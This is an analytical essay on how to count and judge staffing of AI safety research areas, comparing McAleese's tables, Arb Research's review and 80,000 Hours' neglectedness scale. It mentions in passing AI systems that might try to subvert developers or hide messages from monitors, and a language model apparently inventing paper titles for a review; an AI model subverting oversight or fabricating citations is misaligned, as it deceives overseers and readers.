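| Category | Organisations | FTE | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 15 | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research, 30 each |
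| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, 50 |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 | OpenAI, 15 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 3 | 29 | David Krueger's group, 15 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research, 6 each |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | Redwood Research, 10 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group, 8 |
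| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | PIBBSS and ACS, 5 each |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | Dovetail Research, 5 |
| Seven other categories | 7 | 20 | Epoch AI, 5 |

The miscellaneous category holds 190 people, or 31% of the total. McAleese describes it as mostly experimental work that covers several areas or is hard to place, such as robustness and ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Any of these people could belong in a row that looks almost empty. If 15 of them work on AI control (getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to subvert their developers), the number of people in that row more than doubles.

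About 60 of the 190 work at Apart Research (30 FTE), MATS (20) and the London Initiative for AI Safety (10), which mainly train or support other people rather than research safety problems themselves. Training researchers is also a requirement, and possibly an important one, but the table has no row for it and counts these people as research staff.

Two other large rows each depend on a single organisation. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers and make up a third of that row. The UK AI Security Institute supplies half of the evaluations row, so a change in the British government's priorities could halve it. Some of the institute's 50 people probably belong in other rows, because Arb Research finds that the institute's staff also work on AI control and mathematical guarantees of safety.

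The categories also sort work by different criteria. "Safety of large language models" describes what people study, "interpretability" describes how they study it, "evaluations" describes what they produce, and "AI security" describes what they protect against. A group that looks inside language models to build a test for deception would fit at least three of these. McAleese had to choose one, and another careful person could easily have chosen differently.

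Small categories in such a table are therefore poor evidence of a gap. Chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour) is listed with 4 FTE, all at Geodesic, a small research group. But Aether, listed with 3 FTE under large language models, also works on it, and so do people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose staff appear in three other categories.

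### Shares and papers

The main alternative to a single label is to divide each organisation's staff among the rows:

FTE in a row = sum over organisations of (staff × share of their time on that row)

Each organisation's shares must add up to 100%, including a share for work that fits no row, so that nobody is counted twice.

When an organisation doesn't publish how it divides its people and money among requirements, a researcher can estimate the shares from its teams or its papers. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, one of which is interpretability. It also names 15 of Anthropic's outputs for the year, three of which are about tracing the circuits inside a model. The table applies each method to McAleese's figure of 40 people.

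| Allocation rule | Anthropic's interpretability FTE | Interpretability FTE in the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| One label for the organisation | 40 | 122 |
| Share of outputs (3 of 15) | 8 | 90 |
| Equal shares for 13 teams | 3 | 85 |

The last figure is almost certainly too low, because interpretability is one of Anthropic's best-known teams and probably larger than average. The share of outputs is a better guide, but it depends on who publishes, so it counts no one on teams that keep their work private. These may include the teams that investigate misuse of Anthropic's products.

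The single label causes the opposite error at Google DeepMind. The company also has an interpretability team, but McAleese put all 30 of its people under miscellaneous research. His interpretability row therefore has too many people from Anthropic and none from Google DeepMind, and the table alone doesn't show whether the total is too high or too low.

Counting papers instead of people can reverse a ranking. Arb Research lists six outputs and estimates 3 full-time equivalents (FTE) for the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. It lists three outputs and estimates 30 to 60 FTE for pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple tools to study a model's internals for work on specific safety problems. The learning-theoretic agenda therefore has twice as many listed outputs but at most a tenth as many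 people.

Fractional shares can also add up to a sizable FTE figure when many people each spend a little time on a requirement, so anyone who uses them should report how many people spend most of their time on it.

### Arb Research's estimates for each agenda

The *Shallow review* is the only one of these sources to estimate FTEs for most agendas. According to *Methodology*, the team collected every arXiv paper from the 12 months to 30 November 2025 whose title or abstract included "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. It added posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, along with lists compiled by others. Language models first sorted more than 3,000 links, then people reviewed them by hand and kept about 700. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

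The team searched thoroughly for papers but paid much less attention to the staff figures. It spent about two hours on each entry, says it has little specialist knowledge of most of them, and doesn't explain how it estimated FTEs. Eleven agendas have the same range of 10 to 50 FTEs, and ten have 1 to 10, so the estimates look more like brackets than separate counts.

The smallest estimates are 3 FTE for the learning-theoretic agenda, 4 for work on how human learning could guide AI training, and 1 to 5 for brain-like AGI. The largest is more than 500 for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models until they behave well, as most AI companies do before releasing a product. The estimate for reverse engineering is 100 to 200. Safeguards that block harmful outputs, tests of capabilities, and attacks on models to expose their weaknesses each have an estimate of "100+".

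Many of the ranges are too wide to show whether an agenda is neglected. Three agendas, including chain-of-thought monitoring, have a range of 10 to 100 FTE. If someone judged that a requirement needed 40 people, that range could mean it was badly understaffed or had more than enough people.

The table compares these estimates with McAleese's categories. The two counts were about two months apart, so growth can't explain the differences.

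| Subject | McAleese's FTE | Arb Research's FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 10 to 100 |
| AI with mathematical safety guarantees | 1 | 10 to 100 |
| AI control | 11 | 5 to 50 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 20 to 70 |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 384 to 934, adding 14 agendas |
| Evaluations | 100 | At least 361, adding 12 agendas |

McAleese's figure falls within the range for control, reinforcement learning and brain-like AGI. He gave each organisation a single label, so his table misses much of the work in the first two rows, which happens at organisations he filed elsewhere. A list of neglected areas based on his table would put both requirements near the top, though it isn't clear that either belongs there.

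The last two rows differ for another reason. *Methodology* explains that people and work can appear under several agendas, which helps readers find researchers but means that adding up the estimates can count the same people twice. For example, the entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTE, so adding them would give 60 to 120 FTE for what may be one group. The lower ends of all the review's estimates total about 1,640 FTE, nearly three times McAleese's 604, though iterative alignment accounts for more than 500 of the 1,640.

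Some of the estimates may also be headcounts rather than FTEs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the web version of that entry, gives the full author lists for its three papers. The lists contain 47 different people, 35 of them on a single paper from Anthropic, which is within the estimated range of 30 to 60. But many of these people probably spent only part of the year on the papers. If they spent a quarter of their time on average, the three papers would account for about 12 FTE. The estimate could still be right, since other people may be doing similar work they haven't published, but nothing on the page supports an estimate that high.

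One reader found that the review's entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, included three invented paper titles, each linked to a real paper with a different name. The entry also cited a critique that didn't exist. The reader, who seemed to work at AE Studio, suspected that a language model had made these up and wondered how many other entries had the same fault. The review now lists the correct titles, but it is safer to open the links before using it to count papers.

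The review's scope matters most for requirements it leaves out. It excludes misuse, policy, standards and highly secure data centres, so it has no row for protecting model weights. Someone who turned its agendas into a list of requirements would have to mark that one as not covered, because entering zero would report a gap that the review gives no evidence for. The team warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance.

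### Dividing money among research directions

Money is harder to allocate than people because a grant often has no stated subject. A foundation may give general support to an institute that works on six requirements. The sensible default is to divide the grant in the same proportions as the institute's staff, so any mistake in the staff shares affects the money too.

A 2026 history of the field's research directions shows how much the rule matters. Its table lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, including $764 million in grants, and assigns most of them to 18 directions such as interpretability, evaluations and governance. About $84 million of the grant money had no specific direction.

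By this count, evaluations received about $97 million, mostly because the author assigned them the budgets of the Canadian, Australian and EU institutes. The author put the British government's £100 million taskforce under field-building, which received $326 million. That taskforce is now the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff McAleese's table lists as evaluators, although the history lists its money under field-building. At the author's exchange rate, moving the £100 million to evaluations would raise their total to about $222 million and lower field-building to $201 million.

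Interpretability appears to have received only about $1 million in grants, a small figure because few itemised grants had "interpretability" as their subject. The author calculates that interpretability gets 37 times as much attention in research papers as its grants would predict, but this doesn't show that it is one of the most underfunded areas in AI safety. $1 million would pay McAleese's 122 interpretability staff about $8,500 each for one year, so most of their money must come from somewhere else, such as company budgets and investors. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $50 million from investors in one round, and the author deliberately keeps investments separate from grants.

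The author warns that in any map built this way, the number of events recorded for a direction reflects how much the mapmaker collected, which may differ from how much happened. The years 2024 to 2026 look especially busy partly because the author searched them in far more detail than earlier ones. The author also took newly founded organisations from an analysis of the field's growth, apparently McAleese's, and many recent research milestones from the *Shallow review*. If this history agrees with either source, that may only be because they share data.

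### Searching for one requirement

All these methods start with organisations or papers and assign them to requirements. Another approach is to start with one requirement and look for anyone working on it. This takes longer for each requirement, but it finds people whom a list has misclassified or left out, and it can establish with some confidence that nobody is working on a requirement.

One example is the requirement that, before each release, someone check that supervisors can still catch a model's misbehavior by reading its written reasoning.

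1. Write down what counts. Research on whether models' written reasoning matches how they reach their answers would count, but a paper that only uses such reasoning to improve performance would not. Then list the other names for the work, because different communities use different words. "Steerability", for instance, is a term that some academics use instead of "alignment". For this requirement the search terms would include "monitorability", "faithfulness" and "obfuscated reasoning".

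2. Collect names from existing lists and ignore their totals. McAleese's table supplies Geodesic. Arb Research's entry on chain-of-thought monitoring supplies Aether and 13 individual researchers, and it points to related agendas, such as tests of whether models can hide messages in their text.

3. Follow the papers in both directions, through the work they cite and the later work that cites them. Include the critics. A paper called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* appears in the review both as a critique of this agenda and as one of its outputs, because showing where a safeguard fails is part of the work.

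4. Look where people work without writing papers. This means company job adverts, grant databases, government programmes and the reports that companies publish with new models. Arb Research says that OpenAI's reports, which now run to 60 pages, contain a large amount of its public safety work.

5. Write to everyone who has been active in the past year. Ask what share of their time goes to the requirement, who else works on it, and whether any person or organisation has agreed to make sure it gets done. It's also worth asking a grantmaker who has applied for money to do the work, because rejected applicants may be ready to start. For a requirement that companies must meet, ask an employee whom they would contact if the check failed.

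6. Stop when new searches and conversations produce only names already on the list. A simple calculation can help with this decision. If a search of papers finds 12 groups, and conversations separately find 10, of which 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two searches together have found 14, so about one is probably missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. It works only if the searches are independent, and well-known groups tend to turn up in both, so the true number is likely to be higher.

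7. Record the date, the places searched, each person's share of time and any unanswered messages.

The calculation in step 6 doesn't work if the two searches have no names in common. A lack of shared names usually means that the requirement is too broad or that two communities are working on it without knowing about each other. In the second case, a funder could help by introducing the communities to each other before paying anyone new.

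A search like this may take several days, whereas Arb Research spent two hours on each agenda. Doing it for fifty requirements would take most of a year, so it makes sense to use existing lists to choose which requirements to search for first. Good candidates are those with small or uncertain figures and those that no list includes, such as protecting model weights. A requirement with 100 FTE from several organisations can usually wait, unless they are all working on the same part of it.

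## Testing how far a count may be wrong

Anyone who uses an existing list to choose which requirements to search for needs to know how far to trust its figures. McAleese's 2025 lists give no ranges, so readers have to estimate the error themselves. They can compare totals that different people calculated separately, check how accurate earlier estimates were, measure how much two lists overlap, and work out how the errors affect the figures for a single requirement.

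### Comparing independent totals

One total can be used to check another only if neither counter relied on the other's figures. 80,000 Hours' February 2026 estimate of a "few thousand" people therefore can't be used to check McAleese's 1,100, because 80,000 Hours started from his figure and raised it without a list, a calculation or a range.

Some of the gap between the two figures would have to come from differences in scope, where the counters would agree about what a person does but not about whether it counts. Some would have to come from McAleese missing people his own rule would include, and some from the counts being made at different times.

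| Step | People | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count, September 2025 | 1,100 | |
| Five months' growth at 21% to 30% a year | about 110 | Time |
| Safety staff at AI companies, by Glass.ai's wide definition | about 270 | Mostly scope |
| 27 governance and advocacy groups missing from his list | about 220 | Mostly fact |
| Running total | about 1,700 | |

The company figure is the 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies, minus the 105 FTE that McAleese's two lists give for three of them. The 27 groups appear on a public map of AI safety organisations last updated in March 2026. The table gives each group 8 FTE, the median in McAleese's non-technical list.

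Reaching 2,000 would take another 300 people, and reaching 3,000 another 1,300. They are most likely to be found at universities. The lowest staff estimate based on ETO's paper count, which uses a wide definition of safety, was 2,300 FTE. About an eighth of that would supply the 300, but the 1,300 would take more than half, even before removing university groups that McAleese already lists. So 2,000 is fairly easy to defend, while 3,000 needs either a generous view of academic work or a count that includes support staff.

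Counting support staff could by itself explain the gap between McAleese's count and the "few thousand" given by 80,000 Hours. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 FTE worked directly on the problem in 2022 and about 800 more people worked in complementary roles. He called the second figure highly uncertain, with a range of 2 to 2,357. Together the two groups come to about 1,200 people, more than McAleese found three years later. 80,000 Hours doesn't say whether its "few thousand" includes complementary roles.

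Narrowing the scope can also lower the total. 80,000 Hours describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks from AI. But when a reader asked McAleese whether he had counted only work on misaligned systems, he replied that the technical organisations cover a variety of risks, including misuse. A count restricted to existential risk would leave out some of the people he included.

Hilton's work for 80,000 Hours comes closest to giving the field separate totals. He made three estimates of the number of people, each from a different starting point. One was AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety. Another was an earlier estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science. The third was McAleese's 2022 count, with a few organisations moved between categories. The table gives his central figures in FTE, with 90% ranges in brackets.

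| Starting point | Technical | Governance and strategy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |

Hilton combined the three figures with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which suits estimates that are likely to be off by some factor rather than by some fixed number. The result is 312 technical and 107 other FTE, which he rounded to a total of 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000.

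The close match between the sums of 347 and 348 is not strong confirmation, because both start from lists of organisations and so would miss the same university researchers. Leech's approach includes academics and gives nearly twice as many people. A total made in another way, from papers or a survey, would therefore be a better test of how much an organisation-based count misses than a second list of organisations. The two sums also match even though the AI Watch figure for governance and strategy is almost double McAleese's.

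An error in the starting count also distorts the growth figure. Hilton's estimate of 400 replaced a rougher estimate of 300 that had taken three or four hours. He wrote that the change reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours still cites the 300 to describe the field's growth. Growth to 1,100 is 3.7-fold from 300 but 2.75-fold from 400.

### Checking old forecasts and revisions

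A forecast can be tested against a later count. McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, fitted a curve that grew by 28% a year, which gives 484 technical FTE when extended to 2025. His count for 2025 was 620, later corrected to 604, and he reported an error of about 20%.

The size of that error depends on the starting point. The curve covers only people at listed organisations and gives about 230 for 2022 (484 ÷ 1.28³), but McAleese's full count for that year was 300, including 80 independent researchers and others. Growth of 28% a year from 300 gives 629 for 2025, within 5% of his count for that year.

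Neither result is strong evidence about whether 604 is right. McAleese made the forecast and the later count by similar methods, so if he missed 40% of the field both times, the forecast would still look accurate. A successful forecast is therefore evidence about the field's growth, but only weak evidence about its size.

Revisions to past years are more informative. One reader of the 2025 post noticed that McAleese now estimated more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, whereas in 2022 he had estimated fewer than 50 for that year. The reader thought that the revisions always went upward because each year McAleese notices people who are new to him but have worked on safety for years, and adds them to past counts as well as the present one. If so, today's count must also lack people he will notice later. Based on past revisions, the reader suggested that he was undercounting by 50% to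 100%.

If C is today's count and u is the undercount as a share of C, the true number is C × (1 + u). With u between 0.5 and 1, the 604 technical FTE become 906 to 1,208. Applying the same share to all 1,100 gives 1,650 to 2,200, which would be much closer to the "few thousand".

McAleese attributed the revisions to including more organisations and to switching from the linear ramp to the constant-size rule. Only the first supports the reader's account. Applying the old rule to the new list would separate the two effects.

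| Estimate for 2016 | Technical FTE |
|---|---|
| 2022 list, linear ramp | Under 50 |
| 2025 list, constant size | 108 |
| 2025 list, linear ramp | 33 |

Applying the old rule to the new list gives 33, so the jump past 100 comes from the change of model. The reader's mechanism may still be real, but 2016 is not evidence for it.

The year 2022 allows a better test, because McAleese counted directly at the time. The groups on his 2025 list that had opened by 2022 now have 386 FTE, 29% more than the 300 he counted then. Most of those groups have probably grown since, so he may have missed fewer people at them than this difference suggests. But his 300 included independent researchers, who have no row in the newer list, so the undercount could also be larger. If the true total today is also 29% above his count, the 604 become about 780.

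This is well below the reader's range, but revisions can only reveal people whom the counter eventually notices, not, for example, a researcher in Shenzhen who is missing from every edition.

### Comparing overlapping lists

The overlap between two lists gives an estimate of how many organisations are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, is the one suggested earlier for deciding when to stop a search. Suppose one list has n1 organisations, another has n2, and m appear on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m ÷ n2, is an estimate of the share of all organisations that the first list has found, n1 ÷ N, where N is the unknown total. Setting them equal gives:

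N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

McAleese's non-technical list and the public map can be compared in this way. The map has 47 organisations whose first label is governance or advocacy. McAleese's list has 45 rows, but the comparison leaves out 18 that the map's editors put under other headings, such as forecasting or funding. Of the remaining 27, 20 are among the map's 47 and 7 aren't on the map.

N = 27 × 47 ÷ 20 ≈ 63

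Together the two lists name 54 organisations (27 + 47 − 20), so about nine should be on neither. One of these is Pour Demain, which a reader told McAleese he had left out and which isn't on the map either. With lists this short, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 54 to about 73.

McAleese's list includes fewer than half of the map's governance and advocacy groups. Some of the 27 missing groups are substantial, such as the Institute for Law & AI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a division of RAND, the American research organisation. Others are small campaigns. The map is also six months newer, and its editors describe at least one of the missing groups, Humans in Control, as new. New groups inflate N because the formula assumes that both lists sample the same fixed set.

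A more serious problem is that the lists may not be independent. If one list's makers copy names from another, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. Suppose there are 100 organisations, with 50 on list A and 40 on list B. If the lists were independent, they would share about 20 names, and the estimate would be 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. If copying raised the overlap to 25, the estimate would fall to 80.

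| How list B's makers found their 40 names | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All by their own search | 20 | 100 |
| 20 copied from list A, 20 by their own search | 30 | 67 |
| All copied from list A | 40 | 50 |

In the last row, the formula gives exactly the length of list A, as if nobody were missing.

McAleese's list and the map show some signs of this. Of his 45 non-technical rows, 38 appear somewhere on the map, including the International AI Governance Alliance, to which he gives a single FTE. The seven that don't appear include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which are much better known. Two separate searches would probably agree on the famous names and differ on the obscure ones. McAleese searched the web and might well have found the map or its sources there, which could explain the pattern, though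 nothing in his post confirms this. The map's editors may also have left out institutes that cover AI ethics broadly because they considered them out of scope. Either way, 63 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The best pair of lists would come from people who don't read each other's work. For technical work, McAleese's list could be compared with a list of people who wrote papers labelled as safety, or with a list compiled in Chinese. Both lists must still cover the same kind of organisation, or they will barely overlap.

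Capture-recapture estimates organisations, not people. Nine missing groups could mean twenty staff or two hundred.

### Carrying the error down to one requirement

A total for the field is more reliable than the estimates for individual organizations. In 2022 McAleese put DeepMind at 20 researchers, with a 95% range of 5 to 60, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 25, with a range of 5 to 50. The DeepMind figure could be four times too high or three times too low. Hilton used the same count to estimate a technical total of 267, with a 90% range of 110 to 552, roughly a factor of two in either direction.

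Totals have smaller percentage errors than single entries because the errors in the entries partly cancel. If the estimates for k organisations of equal size each have a typical error of 60%, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in their sum is 60% ÷ √k. That is 7% for 69 organisations, 20% for nine and 60% for one.

Another kind of error is assigning someone to the wrong requirement, which changes two rows but not the total. The invented example below starts with McAleese's technical total of 604 people, four of whom work on one requirement, all at the same group.

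| Error | Total (listed as 604) | Row (listed as 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The group has 6 people, not 4 | 606 | 6 |
| The list lacks another group of 4 | 608 | 8 |
| The other 600 people spend 2% of their time on the requirement | 604 | 16 |
| All three | 610 | 22 |

The three errors are each modest and together change the total by 1%, but they leave the row's count at less than a fifth of the true number. The third would mean that twelve people at large organisations work on the requirement under another label, which is quite likely for any subject that AI companies care about. This kind of error seems to have happened with chain-of-thought monitoring in McAleese's list.

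The count in this row can also be too high. If the four people spend only a quarter of their time on the requirement, it has one FTE. The count is therefore "between 1 and 22", and reporting only "4" leaves out that range, which is the most useful information about it.

Errors in the total matter less to most decisions than errors in a single row. Hilton stopped after about two days because he didn't expect more work to change anyone's mind, and he noted that a field of 300 people and a field of 400 are both highly neglected. That is reasonable for the total but not for a row, since a funder might well treat 4 people and 22 people differently, and a few emails could settle which count is right.

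When only two or three organisations work on a requirement, it is safer to calculate two totals, one from the lowest plausible figures and one from the highest. The higher total should include an allowance for a group that nobody has found and for small shares of time at large organisations. If the range is still too wide to act on, the first organisations to ask are those that contribute most to it. In the example, these are the large organisations, which account for 12 of the 18 possible extra people.

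### What established surveys fix in advance

Official statisticians avoid many of these problems by settling the rules before they collect anything. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* counts work as research only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. It sets conventions for borderline cases so that two countries will count identical laboratories in the same way. It also recommends collecting figures from the organisations that carry out the research, because funders often don't know how a recipient spent their money and the same grant can pass through several organisations. When a definition changes, Eurostat marks a break in the series so that readers don't mistake the change for growth.

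A closer model for AI safety is G-FINDER, a yearly survey of spending on research into neglected diseases, run by the nonprofit Policy Cures Research. These diseases mainly affect poor countries, and people began tracking the money for much the same reason that people count AI safety researchers, to see where too little was being done. The survey's published scope lists the diseases it covers and which kinds of product, such as vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests, count for each. The survey team collects reports from both funders and recipients, so it can compare their accounts of the same grant, and it records money paid out rather than money promised.

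For AI safety, the equivalent would be a list of requirements, each with the kinds of work that count towards it. A count of work on protecting model weights might include security engineering at AI companies and exclude general cybersecurity research. Hilton came closest to writing such rules, though only for the field as a whole. He left out people still training for the work, engineers building systems that might help safety researchers but weren't designed for them, and work that reduces existential risk only indirectly. Under these rules, some of the 30 FTE that McAleese lists at MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI might not count.

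The great strength of McAleese's counts is their openness. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* links to his spreadsheets and the code behind his graphs, so anyone can change a rule and see how the results change, as with the estimate for 2016 above. The counts lack a fixed scope from one edition to the next, a range for each entry, and confirmation of each number by the organisation concerned. Confirmation would be easy to get for most of the 114 rows but much harder for the AI companies, which declined to give Parmy Olson their safety headcounts.

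One way around this is to publish a combined figure, as G-FINDER does for drug companies' spending. The leading AI companies could report their staff on each requirement to a trusted outsider, who would publish only the sum. No company would have to publish its own number, and the sum would still show whether dozens or hundreds of people across the industry guard model weights.

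## Deciding when a count shows neglect

If a careful search finds that between 4 and 22 people work on a requirement, someone still has to decide whether that is too few. People who set priorities do this in several ways, often without saying which. They may treat any small number as too few, compare the count with the number of people in another field or with the effort going into making AI more capable, put it into a formula, or ask experts how much work the requirement needs.

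### Small numbers and comparisons

The simplest rule is a threshold, such as calling a requirement neglected if fewer than ten people work on it full-time. This is a reasonable way to choose what to look at first but a poor way to judge neglect, since requirements need very different numbers of people.

Comparisons with other fields usually involve climate change. A reader of McAleese's 2025 post called the AI safety numbers puny, comparing its count of 1,100 people with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in UK green jobs in 2023, about 630 times as many. But the UK figure covers whole industries, so it presumably includes people who install and maintain equipment, whereas McAleese counted only staff at organisations that work on AI safety. It would be fairer to compare only the researchers and policy staff in each field.

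McAleese replied that it is hard to choose the right comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 full-time equivalents and the law of universal gravitation took only Isaac Newton. He thought recent technical projects with a specific goal were the best guides, and concluded from them that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His staff figures for those projects came from ChatGPT, so they need checking. Even if they are right, whether AI safety meets this benchmark depends on which count one accepts, because his own count of 1,100 falls short while the estimate by 80,000 Hours does not. Another reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a reason to aim above the benchmark when in doubt.

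Comparisons are more reliable when the gap is very large. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. No likely counting error would close that gap, but its size doesn't show which problem is more important or easier to solve.

The ratio of capability spending to safety spending is probably between tens and hundreds to one, but it is hard to judge neglect from it because nobody knows what it ought to be. The ratio matters most for requirements whose workload grows with capability spending. If companies release twice as many powerful models, someone has to test twice as many, so a fixed number of testers falls behind. The ratio matters less for a law protecting whistleblowers, which takes about the same effort to write whether companies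 spend $100 billion or $300 billion on AI.

### The diminishing-returns formula

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argues that in a field with many separate problems, the total benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested:

V = k ln R + c

V is the total good done, R is the number of people or dollars, and k and c are constants that depend on the field. The value of one more person is the slope of this curve:

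dV/dR = k ÷ R

For the same k, one more person adds ten times as much in a field of 10 as in a field of 100. McAleese counted 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If k stayed the same, the value of one more person fell to 400 ÷ 1,100, or about 36%, of its 2022 value.

The logarithm comes from assuming that a field's problems differ greatly in difficulty, with about as many taking 1 to 10 years of work as 10 to 100. If people solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in total effort solves about as many problems as the one before. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that harder problems aren't generally more valuable and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. As evidence, he points to new drug approvals in the United States, which have followed a roughly straight line over time even though resources for drug research have grown exponentially.

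The logarithmic approximation is least accurate at the very start and the very end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy uses the logarithm by default but modelled the returns to GiveWell's grants with a curve on which marginal value falls as R to the power of −0.375. The table shows how much this choice matters.

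| Curve | Value of one more person at 1,100, relative to 400 | Value of one more person if the true count is twice the published one, relative to the published one |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, k ÷ R | 36% | 50% |
| Square root | 60% | 71% |
| Curve for GiveWell's grants | 68% | 77% |

If returns are logarithmic, counting only half the people makes one more person look twice as valuable as they are. Comparing two counts is safer if both miss the same share of people, because the errors cancel, but they don't cancel if one count was more thorough. Suppose the 2022 count missed 200 people and the 2025 count missed nobody. The value of one more person would then have fallen to 55% of its 2022 level (600 ÷ 1,100), instead of 36%.

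The formula also needs k, which no headcount supplies. The 80,000 Hours framework gets at it by asking what share of a problem people would solve by doubling the effort on it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* explains that doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1% where it is slow. On the logarithmic curve, doubling R adds k ln 2, so if W is the value of solving the whole problem and s is the share that a doubling would solve:

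value of one more person = s × W ÷ (R × ln 2)

Two equally important requirements could differ in both staffing and how much more staff would help. If 10 people work on one, doubling them might solve 1% of the problem. If 100 people work on the other, doubling them might solve 20%. One more person would then accomplish twice as much on the second (0.20 ÷ 100 against 0.01 ÷ 10), although it already has ten times the staff.

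Critics object that anyone who can estimate all three factors already knows how much good an extra person would do, so counting people is unnecessary. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that multiplying the factors gives the expected value only under idealised definitions, and that factors defined this way are no longer rough heuristics. He argues that the people and money already committed are easy to measure but hard to translate into the value of adding more. Defenders of the framework answer that most people find it easier to guess what doubling the people and money would achieve than what one extra researcher would. That seems right for a large field, but when only three people work on a requirement, it may be just as easy to ask them what a fourth would do.

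### The 80,000 Hours scoring scale

80,000 Hours turns counts into scores to make these comparisons quicker. A higher score means a more neglected problem, and every two points stand for a tenfold difference in the count.

| Full-time staff | Direct annual spending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | $100,000 or less | 12 |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 100 | $10 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 6 |
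| 10,000 | $1 billion | 4 |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | 2 |
| 1 million | $100 billion | 0 |

Between the rows, the score for staff is:

score = 12 − 2 × log₁₀(number of people)

This gives a score of 6.8 for 400 people and 5.9 for 1,100. If the true number is twice the count, the score is 0.6 too high, whatever the size of the field. The requirement from the start of this section scores 10.8 if it has 4 people and 9.3 if it has 22.

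These differences look small because the scale is for comparing problems as different as factory farming and global health. A problem's total is the sum of its scores for neglectedness, importance and solvability, which have similar scales. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by 4 points or more, and treats a difference of 3 or less as a close call. A 3-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 32. In McAleese's technical list, chain-of-thought monitoring has 4 people and interpretability has 122, so their scores differ by 3.0. That gap is still a close call if the two are otherwise equal, and so are most of the other gaps in his table. Doubling a count can't overturn a ranking that meets the 4-point standard, but few rankings of requirements within AI safety will meet it.

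Choosing between people and money can change a score more than an inaccurate headcount can. When the scores for people and money differ, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that is where most of the resources are. The 1,100 people score 5.9, while the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects its funders to give in 2026 scores 3.5, so AI safety looks about 17 times more crowded when measured by money. The gap exists partly because the scale equates one worker with $100,000 a year, while a safety researcher at a leading AI company costs many times that, and partly because promised money may not pay anyone for years.

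The framework's example of this rule mistakenly gives a score of 4 to a problem that receives $10 billion a year. Its table gives that amount a 2, a tenfold difference.

Averaging scores can also mislead. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* warns that adding scores on a logarithmic scale can bias the result, and that the bias can grow with the uncertainty. Suppose a requirement is equally likely to have 1, 4 or 22 people. The average score is 10.7, which corresponds to about 4.4 people and a marginal value of 0.22k. But the average of k ÷ R is 0.43k, nearly twice as high, because the marginal value is so large if only one person is working on it. Someone with a wide range should therefore work out the value at each end and average those.

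According to the same source, people who add the scores implicitly assume that the factors are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful if researchers avoid a problem because it is hard.

### When the count is zero

The formula gives no finite value for a requirement that nobody works on, because it divides k by zero. Requirements without an owner often have a count of zero, so the formula fails in the cases where someone looking for gaps most needs it.

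80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, so the highest neglectedness score is normally 10. This is a sensible way to allow for an incomplete search, but it gives a requirement nobody works on the same score as one with ten people.

Another fix is to add a constant to the count, so that the value of one more person becomes k ÷ (R + a). The constant represents help from people working on related subjects. If a is 1, the first person on an empty requirement is worth 11 times as much as the eleventh. If a is 10, the first is worth only twice as much. In practice, estimating a means judging how far related work already covers the requirement.

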